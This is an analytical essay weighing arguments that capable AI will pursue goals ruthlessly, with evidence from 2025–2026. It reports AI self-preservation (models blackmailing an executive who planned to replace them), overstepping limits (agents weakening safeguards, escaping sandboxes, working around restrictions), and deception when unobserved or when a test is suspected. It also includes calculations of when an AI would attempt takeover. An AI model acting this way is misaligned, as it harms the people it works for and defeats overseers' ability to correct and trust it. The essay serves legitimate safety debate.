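Probabilities make the problem clearer. Let Y be the systems that pursue goals and X the systems that do useful long tasks, and suppose that every X is also a Y. Every safe X is then a safe Y, so

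P(safe | X) × P(X | Y) ≤ P(safe | Y)

Suppose that 99% of goal-pursuers are dangerous, but half of those that do useful long tasks are safe. Then P(X | Y), the share of goal-pursuers that do such tasks, can be at most 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%. Out of 10,000 goal-pursuers, only 100 are safe, so at most 200 can do useful long tasks if half of that group is safe.

The commenter who derived this inequality meant it as a defence of MIRI. Systems that do long tasks seemed to this commenter the standard example of goal-pursuers, so they could hardly be that rare. If they made up half of all goal-pursuers, at most 2% of these long-task systems could be safe. The author replied that they could easily be rare, because the case for instrumental convergence relies on a vague measure over all imaginable goal-directed agents, and hardly any of those would complete a particular useful task.

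The two seem to have been counting different populations. A figure of 99% may be plausible for all conceivable goal-pursuers, but useful systems are a tiny minority of those, so we can infer little about them from that figure. Useful systems make up a large share of the goal-pursuers that companies are likely to build, but a 99% figure for that population would have to come from evidence about how companies train AI, not from instrumental convergence. Combining the 99% from the first population with the large share from the second would be diagnostic dilution.

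Forgetting a detail can also make AI look too safe. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalls believing that language models only simulate, and that a little extra training would therefore make them useful superhuman helpers without making them dangerous. He now thinks he was wrong, mainly because he had not properly accounted for the word "useful". A model that can do superhuman work may differ from today's models in exactly the ways that matter for safety.

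### What the commenters added

Several readers argued that the stadium example left things out. One thought the task was too easy. People already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, so developers could assemble a stadium builder from parts they have tested. Nobody knows how to eliminate all diseases, so an AI told to do that would have to create new AIs for problems its developers hadn't foreseen. Any builder also has to deal with some threats, such as squatters and dishonest contractors. The reader thought developers might be able to specify which threats a stadium builder may resist, but doubted they could do this for an AI told to liberate the people of North Korea. The author agreed that a task like North Korea was riskier, but said that eliminating disease still seemed to be a matter of very good science, negotiation and project management, and wouldn't require killing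 people.

Another reply was that training might fail to instil the intended goal. For example, developers might want an AI that builds stadiums legally but end up with one whose goal is to build stadiums, legally or not. If it could get away with it, this AI might threaten the mayor to get a permit or hire gangs to harass the people living on the site.

The same commenter pointed out that building a stadium eventually ends, whereas running it for the highest possible income never does. An AI with that second job might make the stadium's tickets the standard currency, so that the whole economy passed through it. Another reader listed other aims with no end point, such as making money, exploring the universe, or building as many stadiums as possible.

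The author answered that these readers were describing the AI's goals, while the premise described only what the AI does. An AI can build stadiums without having a single stadium-building goal that must be exactly right for people to survive. This is a fair defence of the original objection, but the AI must have some motives, and anyone estimating the danger has to ask what they are. If we also assume that the AI has an open-ended goal and that its training failed, MIRI's conclusion becomes much more likely than it was from "pursues goals" alone.

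The AI might still be restrained in other ways, because developers who fail to teach it to respect planning law may have taught it not to threaten people. It would use gangs to threaten people only if training had failed in both ways.

The essay adds two reasons of its own why a capable system might pursue outcomes without restraint. The first is conflict. An AI that must build stadiums while under attack has to defeat threats, but an AI that can fend off hackers need not resist instructions from the people in charge of it. The second is that intelligent systems with some signs of goal-directedness might pick up the remaining traits of an ideal goal-pursuer. The author doubts this, because developers could make a stadium builder from a team of AIs that had each proved themselves on smaller jobs, or train one AI in an accurate simulation of a city. In both cases, what the system learned about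 building would explain its success, without any broader drive. The author adds that programming models sometimes cheat on the tests for their code but, in the author's experience, had never tried to talk a user into an easier specification.

### Motives that compete with the task

Byrnes, who himself expects superintelligence to be ruthless, has described how it might not be. In his review of Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he pointed out that nothing in the essay proves that humanity is doomed, and listed three ways out, "at least in principle":

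- **A stronger motive.** An AI can want to achieve a distant goal and also want to act with integrity. If the wish for integrity is strong enough, it will outvote the goal whenever they conflict, as it does in many people.
- **A want that stops short of treachery.** The AI reliably steers towards its goal, but developers have built this want in such a way that betraying them doesn't come to look attractive in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks the idea is sound but is sceptical about carrying it out.
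- **No independent pursuit of distant goals.** Developers keep people in the loop and resist the economic pressure to take them out.

Invented figures can illustrate how the outvoting could work. Suppose an AI values a cure for cancer at 100 points and telling a lie at minus 20. If lying to a regulator would raise its chance of finding the cure from 60% to 75%, it would gain 15 points and lose 20, so it tells the truth. If the lie would raise its chance to 95%, it would gain 35 points, so it lies. But if telling a lie lost it more than 100 points, it would never lie, because no lie could gain it more than the 100 points it assigns to the cure. It would still work around failed experiments and closed factories, so by Soares's behavioural test it would still want the cure.

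Carlsmith's 2025 essay criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's book centres on this kind of restraint. He wrote it shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange motives, which would be disastrous in a superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts much of this, including that slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a worthless world if pursued hard enough, and that current methods are unlikely to get such goals exactly right. He also notes that, by the usual argument, even an AI with perfect long-term goals would take over to achieve them.

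He concludes that developers should be trying to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, rather than one with long-term goals that they would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard". Sometimes people will ask it to pursue a distant outcome, such as making money over the next ten years. It would then plan for that outcome because following the instruction means doing so, just as a virtuous person may work tenaciously to save children's lives because virtue calls for it.

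The refusals have to apply to actions instead of results. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible in the world might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow. An AI that refuses to lie won't tell today's lie, even if it foresees that it will tell five later as a result. Similarly, an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown. One that follows the instructions it has now would let people shut it down, even though it couldn't follow any afterwards.

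Carlsmith compares these constraints to filters. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. His intuition is that some mistakes that would be fatal in a goal are tolerable in a filter. Suppose that instead of honesty, training gives an AI "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. Two honest people also disagree about strange cases, and we may still have good reason to trust both in a new situation.

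Carlsmith makes the same point with pictures of cats. Image classifiers recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs fairly reliably, though certain doctored pictures fool them but not people. Producing the most catlike image possible is a harder test of a classifier's concept of a cat, because a search for extremes will find the concept's flaws. A filter on an AI's actions is more like ordinary classification, since it only has to recognise forbidden actions when they come up. But the comparison supports Carlsmith's claim only if the AI isn't also searching for actions that the filter wrongly allows, and the main worry about restraints on a powerful planner is that it will search for them.

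### Loyal friends and "schmoyal schmends"

A LessWrong discussion considered giving an AI virtues instead of prohibitions. Such an AI would try to embody certain traits and think about consequences in order to do so. Being a good friend, for example, sometimes requires organising a birthday party, which the AI would plan as any consequentialist would. If developers want an AI that maximises human flourishing but get one that maximises something slightly different, its best strategy may be to take over the world first. If they want a loyal friend but accidentally get a slightly different "schmoyal schmend", it is much harder to see why it would take over the world.

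One answer, much like Mowshowitz's, was that power helps with everything, including virtue. On this view, an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to others could seize power and force everyone to be equal. But that AI would be maximising future equality, while the proposal was for an AI that treats people as equals now.

Suppose an AI's job is to report the temperature of a chemical reactor. If it has the virtue of honest reporting, it reads the thermometer and writes down the number. If its goal is for the report to match the temperature, it can also write down any number and heat the reactor until the two agree. The goal leads to the same behavior as the virtue only if someone rules out every way of tampering with the reactor.

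A sceptic in the discussion had tried hard to find a general method of turning intelligence into action other than predicting consequences, and had found nothing convincing. A virtue looked to this sceptic more like a finished set of behaviours, which programmers would have to write out one situation at a time. Another participant thought the proposal hid most of the difficulty. If developers knew how to keep a powerful planner serving a virtue, they could probably use the same technique to keep it serving people. And if the virtuous part of the AI gave the planner a very hard or unlimited task, taking over might be the easiest way to do it.

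So virtues don't remove the problem of controlling a planner, but this reply doesn't show that the problem can't be solved. People plan parties, careers and wars, and friendship or conscience sometimes stops them from using the most effective means.

### From "don't lie" to "don't get caught"

Byrnes accepts that human motives can restrain human planning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that nobody knows how to build such motives into the kind of AI he expects. He calls reinforcement learning and planning with a model of the world "ruthless-ifiers", because he thinks they turn harmless-sounding objectives into frightening ones. In his examples, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes an order to maximise the probability that the human is happy, which the AI could do by forcibly drugging the person.

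The second change can happen because developers can punish only the lies they detect. Suppose an undetected lie earns an AI 1 point, a detected one costs it 10, and the chance of detection is *p*. On average a lie earns

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below about 9%. A system that looks for the highest score will give up the lies that developers are more likely than that to discover and keep the rest. If the penalty for a detected lie were 1,000 points, telling any lie with less than a 0.1% chance of discovery would still raise the expected score.

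A commenter doubted that this calculation would benefit an AI in practice. If safe opportunities to lie are rare and the punishment is severe, an AI that is simply honest might score better than one that is always looking for a chance to lie. Similarly, the commenter argued, someone who pretended to care about their friends and exploited them whenever possible would end up with few friends, because people are good at reading one another.

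Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can notice when honesty would serve its goals and do whatever an honest agent would do. At best, training would then favour neither agent, and it would more likely favour the ruthless one. He also doubted that keeping up a pretence takes much effort, since people can discuss a television show's plot and then its actors without getting confused. The commenter pointed out that humans evolved in a contest between deceivers and people trying to detect them, and most of us did not become sociopaths. Byrnes thinks this is because evolution had no way to give people a ruthless drive to have lots of grandchildren, and because people are not strategic enough to make good use of one. He expects neither limitation to apply to a superintelligence.

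A second commenter observed that a planner maximises its own internal evaluation of a plan, which might use concepts it has learned, such as loyalty or promise-keeping. A long search could still find a plan that scores well on the learned concept of promise-keeping without keeping any promises. But a planner that chooses plans because of flaws in its own concepts will also be bad at engineering. Developers therefore have to reduce this weakness to make AI useful, and what they learn may help make social motives such as loyalty more robust.

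Byrnes's argument is about what happens by default. He believes the human brain also runs on reinforcement learning and planning, and that evolution added social instincts which keep most people from being ruthless. He says a way to do the same for AI "probably exists", though he can imagine that it requires growing up with a human body in a human community, which would be useless to developers. On his account, a mind can be powerful enough to invent science and still have restraint. He is pessimistic because he doesn't expect anyone to find out how to give AI that restraint in time.

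That is a forecast about research, and informed people disagree about it. The commenter who proposed training an AI's character throughout its learning thought this was more than 50% likely to produce AIs with decent motives, but was less comfortable about superintelligence. Even a much smaller chance of success would matter for a forecast above 90%. If the forecaster in the earlier illustration, who was 95% sure of each of the other two steps, allows a 5% chance that some restraint holds, the probability of an unrestrained system with the wrong preferences falls to about 86%.

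### Paperclips and staples

Yudkowsky replied to Amodei that an AI wanting paperclips and staples would behave just like one wanting only paperclips. If so, having many motives would not by itself restrain an AI, though one might hope that it would balance them against one another.

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the human desire for oxygen with the open-ended desire to make the world better. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen at home. Somebody with both desires can never be fully satisfied, they argue, and neither can an AI if even one of its many preferences is open-ended.

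A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an AI puts *x* units of resources into paperclips and *y* into staples, and values the result at

U = 100*x* / (1 + *x*) + 0.01*y*

The paperclip term levels off. Its first unit is worth 50 points, but no number of units can bring it to 100. Each unit of staples always adds 0.01 points. The marginal value of paperclips is 100 / (1 + *x*)², which falls to 0.01 when *x* reaches 99. From then on, the AI puts every further unit into staples. With a million units, it puts 99 into paperclips and 999,901 into staples. It looks as if it wants only staples, and Yudkowsky is right about an AI like this.

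However, the 99 units are enough to give the AI 99% of the value it can get from paperclips. If the first term measured human welfare instead, people would get nearly all the welfare that the term rewards, while the AI covered the rest of the universe in staples. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on another claim, which he calls the only load-bearing one, that none of the things the AI wants will be a future full of happy, caring beings. He says the chance that even one of 100 uncontrolled goals would be like that is practically zero, and compares it to monkeys typing Shakespeare. He says training on human writing may make it much more likely, but not likely enough. This is a claim about what training produces, and the arithmetic of many goals does not support it.

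The open-ended term matters most when the AI considers taking over. Suppose it can have a million units peacefully or try to seize a trillion, and that failure would leave it with nothing. It values the peaceful option at about 10,098 points and a successful takeover at about 10 billion, so it should try if its chance of success is better than about one in a million.

If we replace 0.01*y* with 100*y* / (10,000 + *y*), the staple term also levels off, but much more slowly. The AI still puts about 99% of its million units into staples, so it looks almost as single-minded as before. But it already has 198.99 of a possible 200 points, so it has very little to gain from a takeover.

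| Staple term | Value of staying peaceful | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success needed | The same, if the AI also loses 5 points for using force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never levels off | 10,098 | 10 billion | About 1 in a million | About 1 in a million |
| Levels off slowly | 198.99 | 200 | About 99.5% | It never tries |

A slight dislike of using force is enough to keep the AI peaceful, even if it is certain to win, when every term levels off. But if one term is unbounded, a large enough gain in that term will outweigh any fixed dislike. So the argument that many goals behave like one is frightening mainly if at least one of them is unbounded and restraint is just another term in the same sum. An AI with a filter would exclude forbidden plans from the comparison, however many staples they would produce.

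Carlsmith questions the claim that at least one of an AI's motives will be open-ended. That claim depends on training producing a wide variety of motives, but an AI might care about only one thing, such as something close to the reward it received in training. Companies want AIs that pursue results over several years, but he sees little commercial demand for one that wants to control every galaxy forever. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that an AI could take over with practically no downside, so its aversions would never outweigh such a desire.

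But Carlsmith can't rely entirely on filters either, because he thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea. An AI that must never risk breaking a rule may be too cautious to be useful. He expects safe AIs to have constraints with a finite weight, which developers must make strong enough to hold but weak enough that the AI can still do its work. According to the table, no such weight is safe in every situation if one of the AI's goals is unbounded. His proposal therefore works only if the AI has modest ambitions or few opportunities to take over.

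Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how an AI whose goals all level off could still use endless resources. An AI that only wanted a certain car to be red might spend them on checking that the car was red and defending it against anyone who might paint it blue. Each additional check would bring only a tiny benefit, so a slight aversion to harming people would be enough to stop this AI, but nothing would stop it without that aversion. They add that even an AI satisfied with a few solar systems would start by mining the Earth, and might fear that people would build a rival to it. In their view, such an AI would need a positive reason to leave us the resources we live on.

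*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests using motives that level off. Developers would give an AI almost everything it wants, where this takes few resources, unless they catch it acting against them. An AI might, for instance, want high scores on its work, which take almost no resources to provide. If developers promise it 99% of what it could get, and it is 90% sure that they will keep the promise, rebelling is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 89%.

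The risk is the same as with the staples. If 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, the ambitious part determines its behavior once the rest is satisfied, although the AI would still be reluctant to lose its guaranteed reward. Redwood does not expect the method to control AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

### Ways around a rule

A restraint can also fail while the AI obeys it. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. If an AI won't lie, it will look for the most effective plan that involves no lying, and that plan may be nearly as bad. Forbidding more actions may only lead it to another harmful plan that isn't forbidden. Carlsmith concedes that if an AI has a great many routes to power, the usual argument predicts that it would take over even if it followed human moral rules perfectly, because it would find a permissible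 way to do so.

Carlsmith answers that developers can also limit an AI's routes to power. An AI that works under close monitoring and has few ways to seize power needs only enough inhibition to rule out those few. This seems reasonable for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with safety research before anyone builds something stronger. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, and he calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

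An AI's restraint also might not carry over to a successor it designs. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that an AI with an aversion to *personally* committing murder has no particular reason to give its successor the same aversion, whereas an AI that wants more people to live has a reason to pass that goal on. The participant compared the aversion to disgust at picking up insects, a task most of us would gladly leave to someone else.

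Another participant answered that some motives cover what an agent sets in motion as well as what it does itself. For example, someone who builds a robot to murder you is a bad friend, even if they don't do the killing themselves. The participant also described a preference about the whole course of events. An AI that wanted a certain person to *end up* with power might lock him somewhere safe, take control of everything, and hand it over to him years later. If it wanted him to *keep* power throughout, it would have to let him go on correcting it, and so would its successor. The participant offered this as a toy example, not a plan for a real AI. The other participant thought such motives become more reliable as they come to resemble goals about consequences.

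## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

In 2023 Soares argued that language models' lack of wants and their failure at long tasks were more or less the same fact. The models have since become much better at long tasks, so we can check what else has changed. If Soares is right, today's systems should steer towards outcomes more reliably than those of 2023. If capable minds also tend towards unrestrained consequentialism, the systems' restraint should be weakening.

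### Results on open problems

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, or a trillion steps for a million numbers. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and computer scientists came to assume nobody ever would. They used this assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved it false with an algorithm whose exponent is 1.9992. For a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the steps, so the result matters for theory but not for practice.

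An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Claude instead developed the algorithm, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (roughly 12 million words) without any human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who specialise in such problems, then simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

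Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a question about a few entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The standard fast methods compute every entry. Claude's algorithm takes one such method, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and leaves out the operations needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with a different set of algebraic identities and failed.

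Claude also settled the invariant subspace problem, which is about linear operators, rules that turn vectors into other vectors. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear operator maps at least one line into itself, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample that an internal Claude model had constructed. It is an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space.

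Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators like this in the 1980s, but for a more general kind of space. Claude's result contradicts two 2023 preprints, one of them by Enflo, which concluded that no such operator exists on a Hilbert space. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof, and three separate checking programs accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

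The most famous result came in November, when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, that six checkers have confirmed it, and that nobody can yet explain why it works. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, so the proof is weaker evidence than the 3SUM session of what a model does when left alone.

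Ngo guessed in 2022 that an AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis without being the kind of agent that pessimists fear, and Claude has since helped to solve it without taking power from anyone. But Yudkowsky had already allowed for a possible exception of this kind, so the result doesn't show which of them is right. A proof attempt can fail in unexpected ways, but it doesn't face the obstacles that a plan in the physical world can, such as a supplier closing or people trying to stop it.

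### Research tasks that take hours

AI companies also give their models less tidy work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them with nobody stepping in. Both The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) report the figures:

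| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results on the longer tasks give some indication of how agents cope with obstacles. If a six-hour task were simply two three-hour tasks in a row, an agent with a 46% chance at each would finish about 21% of the six-hour tasks, well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. Perhaps the agents notice their mistakes and recover from them, which is the ability Soares connected with wanting. Or perhaps staff give agents only the long tasks that agents are suited to. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so even the rise since March is not a measure of ability alone.

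Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a broader measure. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model can complete about half the time. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is slightly more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the benchmark's 2026 update, calculates that they now grow about tenfold per year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder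 to measure".

### Did imitation produce these results?

In February 2026, Byrnes claimed in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that imitation cannot take AIs far beyond their human-written data. A footnote specifies that imitation here means pre-training, so he gives little credit to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. He cites several papers that play down the role of reinforcement learning.

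Imitation may be capable of more than he thought. All the parts of the 3SUM algorithm were already in the literature, including Coppersmith's method, the identity by Arnold Schönhage that it relies on, and the reductions that connect 3SUM to matrices. A model that had learned all of this could have found a combination that no person had tried. Other AI results have been even closer to existing work. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of them were already in earlier papers.

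Byrnes could accept this explanation and keep most of his view. He says that people mostly do things others have done before, that world experts go one small step further, and that language models can do both. He could call the 3SUM algorithm one such step, although two leading specialists had missed it.

Reinforcement learning may instead have supplied what imitation lacked. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, so the papers Byrnes cites may soon be out of date. *METR Time Horizons* gives some support to this by predicting that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing, which suggests that its rapid growth has been driving the recent speed of progress. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning particularly well, since a computer can check a proof and reward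 a correct one automatically.

If this explanation is right, Byrnes was wrong about where the abilities of language models come from, but right that going beyond human data takes something more like consequentialism. His argument then implies that such models will be ruthless unless someone prevents it. Their ruthlessness might still be confined to mathematics. Byrnes does not object to ruthless consequentialist AIs playing chess or designing chips, and a system that searches relentlessly for proofs could be equally harmless. Outsiders cannot determine how much each stage of training contributed, because the 3SUM and invariant subspace results came from internal models that only Anthropic can examine.

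Mathematics may also be the wrong test. Byrnes cares most about his sealed box, where he thinks models could only work out which new ideas to keep by using consequentialist reasoning. In mathematics, a proof checker with no goals can do much of this job. It rejects false proofs, so models could keep building on earlier theorems for a very long time without relying on mistakes.

But a proof checker can't show which theorems are worth proving, or whether a formal statement means what somebody intended. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 computer-checked files did not state the theorem their paper claimed. OpenAI also withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error. Most questions in biology or engineering have nothing like a proof checker, so models would need another way to test their ideas.

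AI research is closer to what Byrnes had in mind, because nobody hands the researchers a precise problem, and the evidence there is more mixed. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff interviewed about the agents criticised their research judgment and complained about "AI slop". The staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least among those the interviewers sampled, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

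METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's analysis was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Gains on clearly defined tasks may also not extend to research with vague goals.

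The 2026 results show that language models can do more than rearrange what people already know. They do not refute Byrnes's claim about the sealed box, because no single session, however long, can test it. But Byrnes does not specify what counts as far beyond human data, so he can describe any new discovery as another small step, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person understands.

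### Signs of goal pursuit

In the 3SUM session, Claude did something other than what the employee had asked, but this can be explained without assuming it had independent goals. The cryptographic constructions were secure only if a certain problem was hard, so looking for a fast way to solve that problem was a sensible way to test them. Even on this explanation, Claude kept working towards a result for millions of words without anyone telling it what to do next, which few people would have expected of a language model in 2023.

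*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for goal pursuit more directly. It compared models trained by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback, where people's ratings of answers provide the reward. The researchers expected the first group to pursue more instrumental goals, as Byrnes's argument predicts, and wrote tasks to test this. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. But the models also differed in size, data and general ability, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning was responsible for any difference. Describing self-copying in a short test also doesn't show that a model would persist if someone got in the way.

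In a larger study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They gave models many pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred, then checked how well a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score, could account for the answers. The fit improved as models became more capable, and the larger models also showed fewer circular preferences of the kind the ticket-buying traveller had.

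Shah's objection that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function has less force here because the questions were about outcomes. A model that answered at random would have fitted the researchers' scores badly. But the researchers asked the models to choose between the outcomes in every pair, which makes it hard for a model to show what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Consistent answers to a questionnaire also show only what a model would say it prefers, and somebody can rank 500 possible futures very consistently without ever acting to bring one about. The study included some more open-ended choices, in which larger models more often picked the outcome with the higher score, but these choices were also hypothetical.

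*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues (2026), points the other way. The researchers asked whether AIs fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They used a standard way of dividing a system's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. The study defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

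incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose somebody wants a room at 20°C. One AI always sets the thermostat to 23°C, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. Another AI sets the thermostat to 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half. Its average setting is 20°C, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first behaves as if it had a different target from its owner's.

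Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several the larger models were more incoherent than the smaller ones. The researchers concluded that future AIs may cause something more like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, that is a problem for the argument from obstacles, according to which consistent pursuit of a goal matters most in long tasks.

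However, incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 20%. If a larger model reduces both to 1, its incoherence is 50%, though its total error has fallen from 10 to 2. The study also measures how models fail, whereas Soares's claim is about systems that succeed at year-long projects and so have some way to keep their errors from piling up. The growing number of long tasks that agents finish is therefore stronger evidence for behavioural wanting than the pattern of their mistakes is against it.

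Together, the studies suggest that models have become better at pursuing the goals people give them. They provide much less evidence that models have acquired lasting goals of their own. Christiano's distinction still applies, because a current agent will usually pursue a different task just as readily if a user gives it one.

### Signs of restraint

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on restraint, gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional business's email account. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

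The researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal, and they knew of no similar case in real use. The rates therefore show that these models' restraint could fail under pressure, but they don't measure how often it would fail in practice. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

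By 2026, some of the evidence came from outside such scenarios. Between March and June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This conclusion is about what the agents could plausibly have done, not whether they did it.

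In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. According to EconoTimes, California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general said were at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments.

Anthropic published a similar admission in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

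In these incidents, the models behaved more as the argument from obstacles predicts than as if they were planning to take power. A restriction blocked the task, and the model treated it as something to get past, like a broken link or a missing file. MIRI says a goal-directed system will treat a person who interferes in the same way. The models' aims were also modest, since they were trying to finish work that people had given them. The incidents suggest that models are least restrained when they don't distinguish a limit from any other difficulty, and developers might be able to teach them to recognise more limits.

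The latest figures suggest that developers can change this behaviour a great deal. In a test with deliberately weakened barriers, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 crossed the limits of its environment in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%. The newer Mythos model is more capable, so restraint rose along with competence in this comparison, which is not what someone would expect if they thought that competence by itself erodes restraint.

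The comparison is less reassuring if the models behave well because they think they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

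As an extreme case, suppose that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's test, and that every violation came from the 4% of scenarios in which the model didn't suspect a test. An overall violation rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of about 78% in those scenarios. The true figure is probably far lower, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it is in one, and a model with good motives may also notice that a scenario looks artificial. But the overall rate alone can't distinguish a model that respects limits from one that respects them only when it suspects that somebody is watching.

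So the record does not show restraint falling steadily as competence rises. Models trained at different times and in different ways have behaved very differently. But systems have repeatedly failed in ways their developers were trying to prevent, and even the best recent models still sometimes fail. A company that runs an agent millions of times would see many violations even if the agent crossed a limit far less often than 3.1% of the time.

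### Are present systems evidence about superintelligence?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think the pessimists give such findings too little attention. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argue that Yudkowsky and Soares are making a claim about what present training methods produce, and so should be able to support it with evidence from present models. They point out that millions of people use these models every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They also argue that a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence is in practice impossible to refute.

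Yudkowsky and Soares reply that language models are "noisy sources of evidence". Companies train a model until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness is weak evidence of what goes on inside it. Many different goals could lead a model to act friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of those goals would produce terrible results if a far more powerful AI pursued them.

Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Without specific evidence, nobody should believe that the cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone, even though such a plot is possible and one could say that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous.

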